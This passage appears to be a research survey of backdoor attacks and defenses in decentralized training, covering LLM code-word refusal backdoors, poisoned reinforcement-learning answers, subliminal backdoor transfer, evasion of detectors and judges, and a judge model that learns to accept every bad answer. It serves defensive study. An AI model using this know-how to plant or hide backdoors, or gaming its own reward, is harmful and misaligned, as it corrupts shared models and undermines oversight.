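| Photographs in 200 categories | 46.9 (28.3) | 9.4 (20.0) | 0.0 (37.3) | 0.0 (43.3) | 0.0 (48.2) |

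Biswas and colleagues report that the attack's success rate fell from over 70% to below 7% in all settings. That is accurate for the first three rows, but in the last row the rate started at 46.9%. In further tests on the color photographs, triggers in the middle of the picture and a trigger made of two separate lines still succeeded 10% to 13% of the time.

The clipping column shows the defense by Syros and colleagues with their original limits, which evidently don't carry over to other models and networks.

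Multi-Krum probably did well partly because of how the attackers behaved. They ignored the models they received so that their backdoor wouldn't weaken, and their own models drifted away from everyone else's as a result. Multi-Krum rejects models that are far from the others, whether or not they contain a backdoor. An attacker that averaged like an honest node would be harder to detect this way.

ARGUS needs a lot of computation. A round took 3.7 to 9 times as long as with no defense, mainly because each node searches every neighbor's model for a trigger in each category. The messages are tiny compared with the models. The researchers suggest that nodes could focus on categories that have already looked suspicious, but they haven't tested this.

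### CHORUS: testing a language model by prompting it

The search in ARGUS makes small changes to pixels, which doesn't work on text because words can't be changed slightly. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* presents CHORUS, a defense for language models built by several of the same researchers. Each node prompts the adapters it receives and judges them by their answers. The attacks in the paper make a model refuse when a prompt contains a code word, as in the opening example.

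Without a defense, there was almost no early sign of this attack. For the first twelve of 24 rounds, the worst-affected honest node refused requests containing the code word about as rarely as in a run with no attacker. Its refusal rate for these requests then rose steeply, reaching an average of 78% across three runs with Llama 2. In one run with a different model, the rate reached 100% at an honest node. Biswas and colleagues conclude that a defense has to stop the poison at the attacker's direct neighbors, before they absorb it and pass it on.

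CHORUS applies two tests to every adapter. In the refusal probe, the node writes a prompt with three sample requests and answers, followed by a new request. Two of the samples are ordinary. The third contains an out-of-place word, such as "Placid", and its answer is a refusal. The new request contains the same word. Language models tend to imitate the examples in a prompt, and an adapter that has already learned to refuse after a code word imitates the refusal far more readily than a clean one. The node tries 30 such prompts and counts the refusals.

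The nodes that received the adapter then share their results, and all of them reject it if most saw refusals in more than 25% of their prompts. For example, if three nodes measure refusal rates of 60%, 40% and 10%, all three reject the adapter because two of the rates are above 25%.

The probe can work without the attacker's code word. When the nodes had similar data and the prompt used "the" in place of the code word, a backdoored adapter refused 60% of the time and a clean one 6.7%. But the probe weakens as training continues. The attacker's average score fell from 93% in round 3 to 47% in round 24, probably because its adapter had tied the refusal so firmly to the real code word that examples in a prompt affected it less.

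The second test looks for a memorized refusal. The node repeats the prompt with a helpful answer in place of the refusal, so that nothing in the prompt encourages the adapter to refuse. It collects phrases that keep recurring in the adapter's most likely answers and pools them with those that the other receivers found. For the most frequent phrases and the longest one, it measures

movability = average of (log-probability of the phrase when the prompt shows it as an answer − log-probability when it doesn't)

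Movability is the change in a phrase's log-probability per token when the phrase is included in the prompt. An adapter that has never learned the phrase becomes much more likely to produce it. An adapter that has memorized the phrase was already likely to produce it, so its movability is close to zero. The node divides the received adapter's movability by its own adapter's, and rejects the received adapter if the ratio is below 0.1 for any phrase. In one case, including the attacker's refusal in the prompt raised the refusal's log-probability per token by 1.07 in the receiver's adapter, which makes each token nearly three times as likely. In the attacker's adapter it fell by 0.08, which gives a ratio of −0.07, below the threshold.

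Stock phrases such as "Here is the" would confuse this test, because every adapter has already learned them. The node therefore drops any phrase that barely changes its own adapter. This assumes that its adapter is clean. If the adapter had already learned the backdoor, the attacker's refusal might barely change it either, and the node could drop the one phrase it needs to test. CHORUS should therefore run from the first round.

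The memorized-string test improves as the node collects more phrases, while the refusal probe gets worse over time. Used alone, the probe missed about 10% of the attacker's adapters and the string test missed about 8%, but together they missed none.

### CHORUS compared with AlignIns

Biswas and colleagues compared CHORUS with AlignIns, a 2025 detector designed to run on a server. AlignIns checks how closely the direction of an update matches the shared model, and whether the update's largest numbers mostly have the same signs as those of the other updates. It discards any update that lies too far from the median on either measure. In the peer-to-peer version, each node applies these checks to the adapters it receives and uses its own adapter in place of the shared model.

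One of the 16 nodes was an attacker. The table shows the percentage of requests with the code word that the attacker's neighbors refused, and the percentage of honest adapters that the nodes rejected. Alpaca and Dolly are collections of requests and answers.

| Model and data | Refusals, no defense | Refusals, AlignIns | Refusals, CHORUS | Honest rejected, AlignIns | Honest rejected, CHORUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
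| Llama 2, Alpaca | 48.2 | 23.0 | 1.9 | 37.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama 2, Dolly | 53.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 34.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3, Alpaca | 62.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 35.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3, Dolly | 60.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 35.7 | 4.7 |

CHORUS caught the attacker's adapter in every round of every run. The remaining refusal rate was at most 2.2%, within 0.6 points of what a perfect detector would leave. Some refusals would remain even then, because a clean model occasionally refuses. The models' error on ordinary text was also nearly the same as with a perfect detector.

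AlignIns stopped the backdoor about as well in three of the four settings. Its poor average in the fourth comes from one of three runs, in which a node became fully backdoored. Its main problem is that it rejects more than a third of honest adapters. By default, it discards anything more than one standard deviation from the median, and in a small group the most distant value is nearly always at least that far away. A node with three neighbors therefore rejects about one adapter per round, even if all three are honest. Seeing more adapters doesn't solve this, because AlignIns still rejected 48% of honest adapters when the researchers calculated the sign check over all 16 nodes in the first round.

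They also tried two detectors designed to inspect a language model on its own. One tries to recover the trigger from words that the model leaks in its answers, but the code word never appeared in 586,120 characters of output from a fully backdoored adapter. The other classifies adapters by the pattern of their weights. It recognized an attacker that ignored its neighbors' adapters, but in all 22 cases it missed an attacker that averaged normally. It had evidently learned to recognize a node that doesn't average rather than a backdoor. CHORUS caught both attackers, though they tested the averaging attacker in only one run.

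With CHORUS, training took three to four times as long. The nodes exchanged only about 400 extra bytes per adapter, compared with roughly 80 million bytes for the adapter itself.

### Auditing with secret test inputs

ARGUS and CHORUS each look for the mechanism of a particular kind of backdoor. The auditors that Pan and Tang propose look for general signs of one and try to surprise the attacker. They keep their test inputs private, so an attacker can't train its model to behave well on those exact inputs. An auditor makes three measurements:

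- **Confidence on nonsense.** The auditor feeds the model meaningless input, such as random words or a checkerboard of extreme colors. A clean model should be unsure of the answer, whereas a backdoored one may lean heavily toward the attacker's category.
- **Stability under noise.** An attacker could train its model to look unsure about nonsense while still reacting to the trigger. Pan and Tang argue that such a model must change its answers abruptly between similar inputs. The auditor therefore adds a little noise to the model's internal representation of a normal input and measures how much the prediction changes.
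- **Uneven activity.** The auditor checks whether a few artificial neurons are far more active than the rest on ordinary inputs. If a trigger is very faint, some neurons need large weights to respond to it.

The auditor scores a model's confidence on each nonsense input by multiplying the probability of the model's top answer by (1 − its uncertainty), where uncertainty is the entropy of the prediction, scaled to run from 0 to 1. With five categories, a model that gives each a probability of 20% scores 0. One that gives 90% to a single category and 2.5% to each of the others has an uncertainty of 0.29 and scores 0.9 × 0.71 = 0.64. The auditor uses the highest score over all its nonsense inputs.

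For each measurement, the auditor then calculates how far a neighbor is from the median of all the auditor's neighbors, divided by their typical distance from that median. It adds the three results to get z and gives the neighbor a grade of e^(−z). The neighbor's trust score is a running average of these grades, and the auditor only averages in models from neighbors that score above 0.4. A neighbor at the typical distance on all three measurements gets a grade of only e^(−3), or 0.05, so honest nodes with slightly unusual data may well lose trust too.

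Well-placed auditors did well in the scale-free networks described earlier. In networks where every node had the same number of links and 30% of nodes were malicious, they cut the backdoor's success rate from 75.4% to 19.3% for text and from 72.6% to 5.0% for traffic signs. On text, FLAME cut it further, to 7.1%, but accuracy fell to 62%, compared with 69% under auditing. On traffic signs, the backdoor succeeded more often under FLAME than under auditing, and accuracy was lower. Only a fifth of the nodes were auditors, whereas all the honest nodes ran FLAME.

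Pan and Tang write that keeping the test inputs secret makes targeted evasion "practically impossible", but their main experiments don't test this. The attackers in those experiments disguised the length and direction of their updates, which fools Krum and similar rules, but did not train against the audit. An attacker who knew what kinds of input auditors favor could train against similar ones without knowing the exact inputs.

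### What the detectors take for granted

ARGUS and CHORUS each cover a narrow class of backdoor. ARGUS looks for a small pattern added to a picture, so it isn't designed to find triggers that are a natural part of the scene, like the racing stripes in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiment. CHORUS recognizes refusals by a list of 18 phrases, such as "I cannot", and its string test assumes that the attacker wants one fixed sentence. A backdoor that made a model write different insecure code each time would probably pass both tests. Pan and Tang's auditors are less tied to a particular trigger, but their measurements are less direct.

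All three methods need enough honest neighbors around each node. In ARGUS, another honest node has to confirm what a node finds. When two attackers sat next to each other on a ring of 16 nodes, each had only one honest neighbor, and no other honest node could confirm what that neighbor found. The backdoor succeeded 48.5% of the time at those two neighbors, compared with 5.7% elsewhere. In a network of eight nodes, half of them malicious, ARGUS required three confirmations so that the attackers couldn't easily get honest nodes flagged as malicious. It then caught only 16% of malicious models, and the backdoor succeeded 26% of the time. CHORUS requires an honest majority among every node's neighbors, because attackers could otherwise outvote the honest ones in the refusal probe.

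An attacker who can choose which nodes to capture may be able to break these conditions. Gabrielli and Tolomei showed how much placement mattered in attacks against BALANCE. But when Biswas and colleagues tested CHORUS with two or three attackers, they placed the attackers so that every honest node had at most one malicious neighbor. In an open network, fake identities could also break the conditions.

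Nodes that use ARGUS or CHORUS must also know their neighbors' neighbors and be able to message them. A group of hospitals can arrange this easily. It is harder if nodes meet new random peers every round, as in RPEL, because they have little chance to build a record of one another. The detectors also need to run each received model separately, so they don't work with secure aggregation.

The evidence on attackers who adapt to a detector is encouraging but thin. In the ARGUS tests, the attackers knew the method, vouched for one another and accused honest nodes. When they also moved the trigger to a new place every round, they mainly weakened their own backdoor. Without a defense, it succeeded 49.7% of the time, compared with 79.0% for a fixed trigger. Under ARGUS, it succeeded 1.7% of the time. Biswas and colleagues trained an attacker to pass CHORUS's refusal probe. The attacker eventually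 passed, but the string test still caught it. The study included only one such run and didn't test an attacker that tried to pass both tests at once. Bouchiha and colleagues argue that researchers have overestimated the security of peer-to-peer learning because most of them test against attackers who don't adapt, but their comparison doesn't include ARGUS or CHORUS.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

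Mathematical results rule out a detector that works against every possible backdoor. For example, *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) proves that checking whether a neural network differs from a given clean function on any input is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. The paper also constructs backdoors that occupy such a tiny part of the input space that a gradient-guided search will almost certainly miss them. This second proof assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional cube, which real images are not. And NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that the backdoors attackers plant in practice are hard to find.

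*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptography to hide backdoors. Its first construction adds a hidden check for a digital signature to a model. An attacker with the secret key can slightly change any input so that it encodes a valid signature, which makes the model give the answer the attacker wants. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the model's output differs from the clean version's. The proof assumes that digital signatures are secure and that the defender can only run the model, not read its weights.

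The other construction hides a backdoor even from a defender who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to simple models whose early layers have random weights that stay fixed during training, and it requires the attacker to choose those weights. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

Neither construction fits the networks described here well. A node receives its neighbor's full weights, so the guarantee for hidden signatures doesn't apply. The nodes also start from shared weights, which the attacker normally doesn't choose. To spread, a backdoor must survive repeated averaging with other models, and a delicate cryptographic check probably wouldn't survive it.

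The result on rare inputs is more relevant in practice. ARGUS uses gradients to search for triggers, starting from a handful of ordinary images. Wang and colleagues introduced "edge-case" attacks in the same paper as their proofs. Obioma and colleagues describe these attacks as targeting unusual but natural inputs that a model already tends to confuse. Such a backdoor needs no added pattern, so neighbors who compared reconstructed triggers might find no trigger in common.

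## Filtering training data and the outputs that peers share

Detectors examine a model after it has learned from its data, while filters are meant to stop the poison before a model trains on it. Filters can be applied in three places. A node can filter its own private data. A server or neighbor can check evidence that a node sends with its update, such as a summary of its data or a proof that the update obeys a rule. In networks where nodes exchange text instead of weights, each node can filter the text it receives.

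### Cleaning private data

Outlier removal is the simplest way to clean a dataset. The node turns each example into a list of numbers, usually the model's internal representation of it or the gradient it produces, and drops the examples that lie far from the rest. Like robust aggregators, this can remove rare but legitimate examples.

In loss-based filtering, a node drops the examples on which the model has the highest error, or loss. This works on mislabeled pictures when their loss stays high after the model has learned the others, as it tends to. But backdoor examples all teach the same response to the same trigger, which is easy to learn, so their loss may fall sooner than that of clean examples. The filter would then keep the backdoor examples and drop some of the clean examples that are hardest to learn.

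Influence-based filtering estimates how each training example affects the model's error on a small trusted set. Retraining without each example would take too long, so a common shortcut compares gradients. If the model takes one training step on example z, its error on a trusted example v changes by about

−η × (gradient for z · gradient for v)

where η is the learning rate and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. If the sum is negative, training on z makes the model worse on v, and the node may drop z.

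Data valuation gives each example or batch a score for what it contributes. The best-known score, the Shapley value, averages a batch's contribution over every order in which the batches could arrive. Suppose a model is 50% accurate before training, 80% after training on batch A alone, 50% after batch B alone, and 74% after both. A adds 30 points if it comes first and 24 if it comes second, so its value is 27. B adds nothing if it comes first and lowers accuracy by 6 points if it comes second, so its value is −3, and the node would drop it. With many batches there are too many orders to try them all, so practical methods sample some.

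Influence and valuation can both miss a backdoor, because poisoned examples may score normally unless the trusted set happens to contain the trigger.

### Two filters for language models

Robust aggregators fail when every node has some poisoned examples, as Zhao, Hu and Liu's earlier experiments showed. Several of the same researchers built a filter for this case. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, have the nodes clean their data once, before training starts:

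1. Each node calculates the gradient that each of its examples produces in one small adapter matrix, and converts it into frequencies, much as audio software separates low notes from high ones. Backdoor examples map many different inputs to one output, a simple pattern that tends to show up at low frequencies.
2. The node groups its examples into clusters and sends the server the center of the largest cluster.
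3. The server clusters the centers from all the nodes and sends back the center of the largest group.
4. Each node adds this shared center to its own examples, clusters them again, and trains only on the cluster that contains it.

The exchange with the server helps a node whose data is mostly poisoned, because the node would otherwise treat the poisoned examples as normal. In the setting with the most uneven poisoning, nodes found only about half of the poisoned examples on their own but nearly all with the shared center.

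In the main tests, 25 nodes fine-tuned a language model to answer questions, and a tenth of each node's examples taught the model to add a malicious link when a trigger appeared. The tests covered four kinds of trigger on four datasets. The backdoor succeeded more than 90% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations without a defense, and in 12 with Krum or the median. It never succeeded with ProtegoFed. The nodes found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples, and in the worst case about a quarter of what they discarded was clean. Filtering took about 13 seconds. When no data was poisoned, it lowered accuracy by less than one point.

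The method fails if poisoned examples dominate the data on all the nodes. An attacker can also try to make poisoned examples look less alike. Zhao and colleagues tested this by linking one trigger to four different outputs, and the nodes then found only 62% of the poisoned examples. But even without the filter, the backdoor worked only 0.75% of the time.

Some harmful data gets into training by accident. People's private messages contain insults and dangerous instructions, and a model that trains on them can stop refusing harmful requests. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *FedDetox* with ten nodes and a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. About 40% of the training prompts were harmful. The nodes used preference training, in which the model learns to favor one answer to a prompt over another, and for the harmful prompts the preferred answer was the harmful one.

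Each node ran a small classifier with 25 million weights, which the researchers had trained to imitate Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with eight billion weights. They compared two ways of treating the prompts that the small classifier flagged. The table shows how often the final model complied with the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test.

| Training | Harmful requests that succeeded |
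|---|---|
| None (original model) | 10.8% |
| Unfiltered data | 30.8% |
| Flagged prompts removed | 25.6% |
| Flagged prompts kept, with a refusal as the favored answer | 14.0% |

Removing the flagged prompts undid only about a quarter of the damage. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of examples showing the model what to refuse, though harmful prompts the classifier missed could also have contributed. Using the flagged prompts to teach refusals worked much better and didn't make the model overcautious, as it refused 5.6% of safe prompts, compared with 7.2% for the original. Truthfulness recovered less well. On a test of common misconceptions, the model scored 45.8% after training on harmless data, 33.9% after training on unfiltered data and 38.9% with the filter.

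A hospital could instead run a full-sized classifier such as Llama Guard 3, but a phone doesn't have enough memory for it. *Responsible Federated LLMs via Safety Filtering and Constitutional AI* (2025) reports that Llama Guard 3 checks 1,000 samples in about a minute on one data-center GPU, so 20,000 examples would take about 20 minutes.

### Nodes that skip the filter

All these filters run on the node's own computer, and its owner can turn them off. They protect an honest owner's node from people who tamper with its data, but they don't stop an owner who wants to spread poison.

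Zhao and colleagues also tested malicious nodes that skipped the filter, trained on poisoned data, and sent the server the center of their poisoned examples to mislead the others. Even with 40% of nodes malicious, the honest nodes found more than 99% of the poison in their own data. But the malicious nodes' updates were still included in the average, and the backdoor succeeded about 40% of the time. Adding FreqFed, a detector that clusters the updates on the server, reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero. FreqFed alone had failed against poison spread over all the nodes, so the two defenses cover different threats. However, FreqFed needs to see each node's update, which many networks are designed to prevent.

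### Secure aggregation hides bad updates too

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates, because the nodes disguise each one with random numbers. Suppose nodes A, B and C have the updates 1, 2 and 3. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 50 for A and B, 20 for A and C, and 7 for B and C, then

- A sends 1 + 50 + 20 = 71
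- B sends 2 − 50 + 7 = −41
- C sends 3 − 20 − 7 = −24

The random numbers cancel out, and the server gets the correct total of 6. Real systems use much larger random numbers and let totals wrap around, like the hours on a clock, so that each message on its own looks completely random.

If C sends an update of 1,000 instead of 3, its message becomes 973, which looks no more suspicious than the others. The server might notice that the total has jumped to 1,003, but it can't tell who is responsible. With a subtle backdoor, even the total would look normal. The server also can't run Krum, the median or FreqFed.

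Some systems compromise by revealing a little more, and *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. Like bucketing, SHARE adds up the updates within random groups of nodes and applies a robust aggregator to the group averages. BREA shows the server the distances between updates, and Multi-Krum needs only those distances to choose among the updates. Both systems leak some information about the nodes' data.

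### Proving that a hidden update obeys a rule

Nodes can also use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to convince others that a hidden number meets a condition without revealing the number. RoFL, a system for federated learning, uses such proofs to limit the size of each hidden update. In the example, C could prove that 3 is within a limit of 5 but could not produce a valid proof for 1,000. EIFFeL lets the operator choose the rule, such as a maximum length or a maximum angle from a trusted update. The nodes split their updates into secret pieces, check them together, and leave out any update that breaks the rule.

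These systems prove only that an update satisfies the rule. A backdoored update that stays within the size limit has a valid proof. The proof doesn't show that the node used honest data, or that it trained at all. The check also takes more work for larger models, because it has to cover every weight. Touat and colleagues note that in DP-BREM+, a later system based on EIFFeL, each node's traffic grows with the number of weights, the number of nodes and the number of bad nodes the system can tolerate.

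The Giskard system needs no server and calculates the coordinate-wise median, a robust aggregator, without revealing any node's update. To find the median for each weight, it gives the nodes a series of thresholds. Each node answers 1 if its value is at or below the threshold and 0 if it is above. If more than half answer 1, the median is at or below the threshold, so the search continues in the lower half of the range. Otherwise it continues in the upper half.

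Take the earlier example of four honest nodes with 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and a bad one with 10. If the search starts between −2 and 2, it goes like this:

| Threshold | Nodes that answer 1 | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 to 1.5 |
| 1.25 | 4 | 1 to 1.25 |
| 1.125 | 3 | 1 to 1.125 |
| 1.0625 | 2 | 1.0625 to 1.125 |

The middle of the last range is 1.09, close to the true median of 1.1.

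Each node splits its answer, a 0 or 1, into random pieces and gives one piece to each member of a small committee, so nobody sees an individual answer. The members add up the pieces from all their nodes and pass the sums up a tree of committees. The top committee adds random noise to the total so that it reveals little about any one node, then announces the result.

A bad node could try to answer 1,000, so the committee uses the pieces to calculate b × (1 − b), where b is the hidden answer. The result is zero only if b is 0 or 1, and the committee replaces any other answer with 0. The check can't detect a false 0 or 1, but such a lie changes the count by only one. In the example, a bad node that always answers 1 can pull the result from 1.1 down to 1.0. It could do the same to an ordinary median by sending a very low value. The system's security proof holds only if fewer than a quarter of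 the nodes are bad.

Giskard also has the median's weaknesses. Touat and colleagues trained 100 nodes, 25 of them malicious, on handwritten digits. Under Xie and colleagues' attack, which sends a reversed version of the honest average, accuracy was 93% when the nodes' data differed moderately but only 18% when many nodes had mostly one digit. A stronger aggregator, CAF, kept accuracy at 97% in that case, but it requires too much computation to run on hidden values. On color photographs, Giskard's median reached only 21% when the nodes' data differed fairly mildly. The attackers in these tests could see every honest update, which Giskard would prevent, so real attackers might do less damage.

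The main obstacle is network traffic. With 10% of nodes bad, the busiest node would have to send and receive 392 gigabytes in a network of 1,000 nodes and almost two terabytes in a network of a million. In the larger network, that is less than a hundredth of the traffic if one committee did all the work. However, these figures are for finding the median of a single number with ten questions, and traffic grows in proportion to the number of weights, according to the researchers' formula. Transferring 392 gigabytes takes 52 minutes on a one-gigabit-per-second connection, so Giskard is impractical even for a small image classifier with a few hundred thousand weights. The accuracy tests avoided this problem by computing the median without the cryptography.

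### Poisoned answers in reinforcement learning

Some networks train language models by exchanging answers instead of weights. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question. A program gives every answer a reward, typically 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't. Many nodes can write answers in parallel and share them as text, which takes far less bandwidth than sharing weights. Each node then trains its own model on all the answers, with

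advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward for the question) / standard deviation of those rewards

Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. When the result is correct, training therefore also reinforces anything else in the answer.

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, exploited this by putting harmful content into correct answers. The poison is most effective while the honest models are still weak. Suppose a question has 12 answers, three of them from an attacker. Early in training, all nine honest answers may be wrong. The average reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each poisoned answer has an advantage of 1.73. Later, if six of the nine honest answers are right, the advantage falls to 0.58.

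In some networks, one node writes all the answers to a question. An attacker who controls that node can make half of the answers correct but poisoned and the other half nonsense, so that the poisoned ones stand out. The attacker doesn't need to know the correct result, because they can have the model answer the question several times and use its most common result.

In the experiments, one of four nodes was malicious. The models had 1.5 billion weights and learned to solve math problems, either in words or by writing code. The researchers tried four attacks and two defenses and averaged the results over five runs.

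| What the attacker teaches | Effect on honest models | Token check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase, "All hail to the thief" | Nearly 100% of answers | Stopped | Stopped |
| Importing the attacker's code library | Over 50% of answers | Stopped | Stopped |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | About 90% of answers | Not stopped | Worked at first, later unlearned |
| Needlessly long answers | Answers more than twice as long | Not stopped | Not stopped |

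The phrase reached nearly 100% in as few as 40 rounds of training. Honest nodes in such a network also spread the phrase once their models have learned it, because they include it in the answers they share.

The token check works if all nodes have the same model. The receiver runs an incoming answer through its own model once and rejects it unless every token was among the model's 50 most likely choices at that point. "All hail to the thief" fails this test at the start of a math solution, but the token "5" after "2 + 2 =" is likely enough to pass. Long answers also pass because the attacker generated them with the same model, by sampling 80 answers to each question and submitting the longest correct one.

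The other defense uses a separate language model with 14 billion weights as a judge, which checks every answer step by step for errors and irrelevant content. Rejected answers get a reward of zero. In a separate test, the judge let through 3.75% of answers with the phrase and 1.54% of those with false arithmetic. It also accepted only about 75% of high-quality honest solutions. A judge with 32 billion weights wasn't better overall. It accepted 96% of the honest solutions but also 37% of answers with the phrase, possibly because it focused on the math. The defense failed completely when the model being trained also served as the judge, because it got no reward for rejecting bad answers and learned to accept them all.

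Because the overlong answers are correct and on topic, neither defense can stop them. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit for each task, which would also cut off honest answers that need the space. They didn't test attackers who try to trick the judge with hidden instructions.

### Traits that pass through clean text

A judge can reject an answer only for problems that are detectable in it, but in subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text that has no visible connection to that trait. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect in 2025, told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model, the student, on those numbers. After training, the student named the owl as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did.

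The effect also occurs in ordinary sentences. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had animal-loving teachers reword sentences on unrelated subjects and kept only the versions that a judge model found faithful. Students of a dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. When the teacher reworded insults about dolphins instead, the increase was still 18 points. The effect was smaller for eagles (11 points) and for elephants and wolves (under three), and it was not statistically significant for owls.

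A backdoor can also spread this way, which is more worrying for networks. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on the teachers' number lists answered in French 23.5% of the time after a woman's name and never after a man's. In another test, students of a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

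In these tests, the students also received the probabilities that the teacher gave to other possible tokens, which carry much more information than the text alone. When students received only the text, as nodes do when they exchange plain answers, transferring the backdoor took 4.5 million number lists instead of 90,000, and the backdoor succeeded at most 17% of the time.

Subliminal learning depends on several conditions:

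- **The same starting model.** *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between the models OLMo and Qwen, in either direction. Dubiński and colleagues got the same result when they tried to pass a skill, counting letters, from one model family to another.
- **A suitable adapter.** Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest at medium adapter sizes and disappeared when they trained all the weights.
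- **A similar context.** In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student of a wolf-loving teacher named wolves 50% of the time when the prompt began with the same standard instructions as in training, but only 13% of the time without them.
- **A trait that transfers.** In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), the effect occurred in eight new kinds of task, but when the task was to summarize text, a love of whales almost always passed on and a love of giraffes never did.

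Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is too fragile to be a reliable channel. But a network that fine-tunes one language model can easily meet the conditions it requires, because the nodes usually start from the same model and often train LoRA adapters with a common prompt format. An attacker can also select data to strengthen the signal, as Dubiński and colleagues did by keeping only the half of the number lists most typical of the teacher.

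The risk to decentralized reinforcement learning is plausible but unproven, because none of these experiments used a network in which honest answers dilute the attacker's. The students also learned to imitate everything the teacher wrote, whereas GRPO reinforces only the better answers.

If the effect does carry over, the answers would contain nothing for a judge to flag. The token check would probably fail too, since a teacher that differs only slightly from the shared model mostly writes tokens that are also likely under the shared model. Testing models for strange behavior afterwards helps only if the tests cover the behavior they picked up. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's, which a test for the teacher's own trait would miss.

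Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated it. In a network, that model runs on somebody else's machine, so the receiver would need to confirm that the sender used the agreed model, for example by recomputing its answers. Nodes could instead use different base models, but they would then lose the token check, which requires identical base models. Using different models might still not be enough, since Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, report a modified attack that worked across different models and survived 11 defenses applied to the data. They recommend also auditing the trained model.

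## Checking the work of untrusted trainers

An open training network lets strangers lend their computers to train a shared model. Since the organizers can't watch those machines, they need to tell from the results whether each one did the agreed work.

### Open networks in late 2026

The table lists the best-documented training runs over the internet by Prime Intellect, Nous Research, and the team (formerly Templar) that trained Covenant-72B.

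| Run | Weights | Who could join | What participants sent | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | Approved participants | Updates | Approval |
| INTELLECT-2 (Prime Intellect) | 32 billion | Anyone | Answers to practice problems | Fingerprints of the computation |
| Psyche Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | Approved participants | Updates | Approval |
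| Templar's first model | 1.2 billion | Anyone | Updates | Loss scores |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Anyone with eight B200 GPUs | Updates | Loss scores |

Lidin and colleagues report that at least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B, with an average of about 17 contributing at a time. According to *ImportAI 449* (2026), the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

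Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 with reinforcement learning in which strangers' machines wrote the answers and trusted machines computed the updates to the weights (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). The company trained its larger model, INTELLECT-3, which has 106 billion weights, on a conventional setup of up to 512 data-center GPUs with fast InfiniBand links between them (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-3*).

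A newer open run, Pluralis-8B, split a single copy of the model across many machines. According to *Agora* (2026), 330 contributors, most of them with consumer GPUs, trained its 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. No party ever held the complete model, so it is hard to copy, but no participant can test the whole model alone.

Gensyn, which develops ways to verify machine-learning work, has stopped its open training experiments. It now lists its reinforcement-learning network, RL Swarm, in an archive and notes that no official swarms are running. Its current verification tool covers running a model but not training one. Binance's *Gensyn's Vision* lists auditable training as a goal for the third quarter of 2026.

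### What verification proves

To verify an update is to show that it follows from the stated starting weights, data and code:

update = C(θ, D, r)

Here θ is the model the trainer started from, D is the data in the order the trainer used it, r is the list of random numbers used in training, and C is the training program with all its settings. A verifier that knows all four can run the program and compare the result with what the trainer sent.

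The equation puts no condition on the training data, D. Suppose a trainer adds 250 poisoned documents to its data and then runs the program faithfully. The update passes if the trainer chooses D, but fails if the organizers fixed D beforehand, because the program gives a different result on the assigned documents. If the assigned documents came from the web and already contained the poison, the update passes, and so do the updates from all the honest trainers.

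Verification suits networks that train on public text, where the organizers can assign the data and inspect it. A hospital could publish a cryptographic hash of its records before training, which would stop it from swapping them later. But an outsider couldn't rerun the training without seeing the records, and the hash wouldn't show whether they were poisoned.

A trainer could instead supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the program correctly. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) estimates that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. For a model with 125 million weights, proving one training step took about 15 minutes. The practical methods provide less certainty but avoid this extra computation.

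### Recomputing a random sample

The simplest saving is to rerun only some of the steps. If the verifier picks each step with probability v and recognizes a bad one with probability d, then m bad steps all escape with probability

(1 − v × d)^m

If a perfect checker examines a random 10% of steps, a trainer who submits 20 bad steps escapes detection 12% of the time, and one who submits a single bad step escapes 90% of the time. Random checks therefore work well against a trainer who cheats all the time to save electricity, but poorly against an attacker who needs only a few bad steps.

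In proof-of-learning, a method from 2021, the verifier chooses the steps less randomly. The trainer saves intermediate copies of the model, and the verifier reruns the stretches in which the weights changed most. The method relies on honest training making mostly small changes, so an attacker can try to avoid being rechecked by keeping its own changes small. Arun and colleagues point to practical attacks on the method and consider it suitable, at best, for low-value work.

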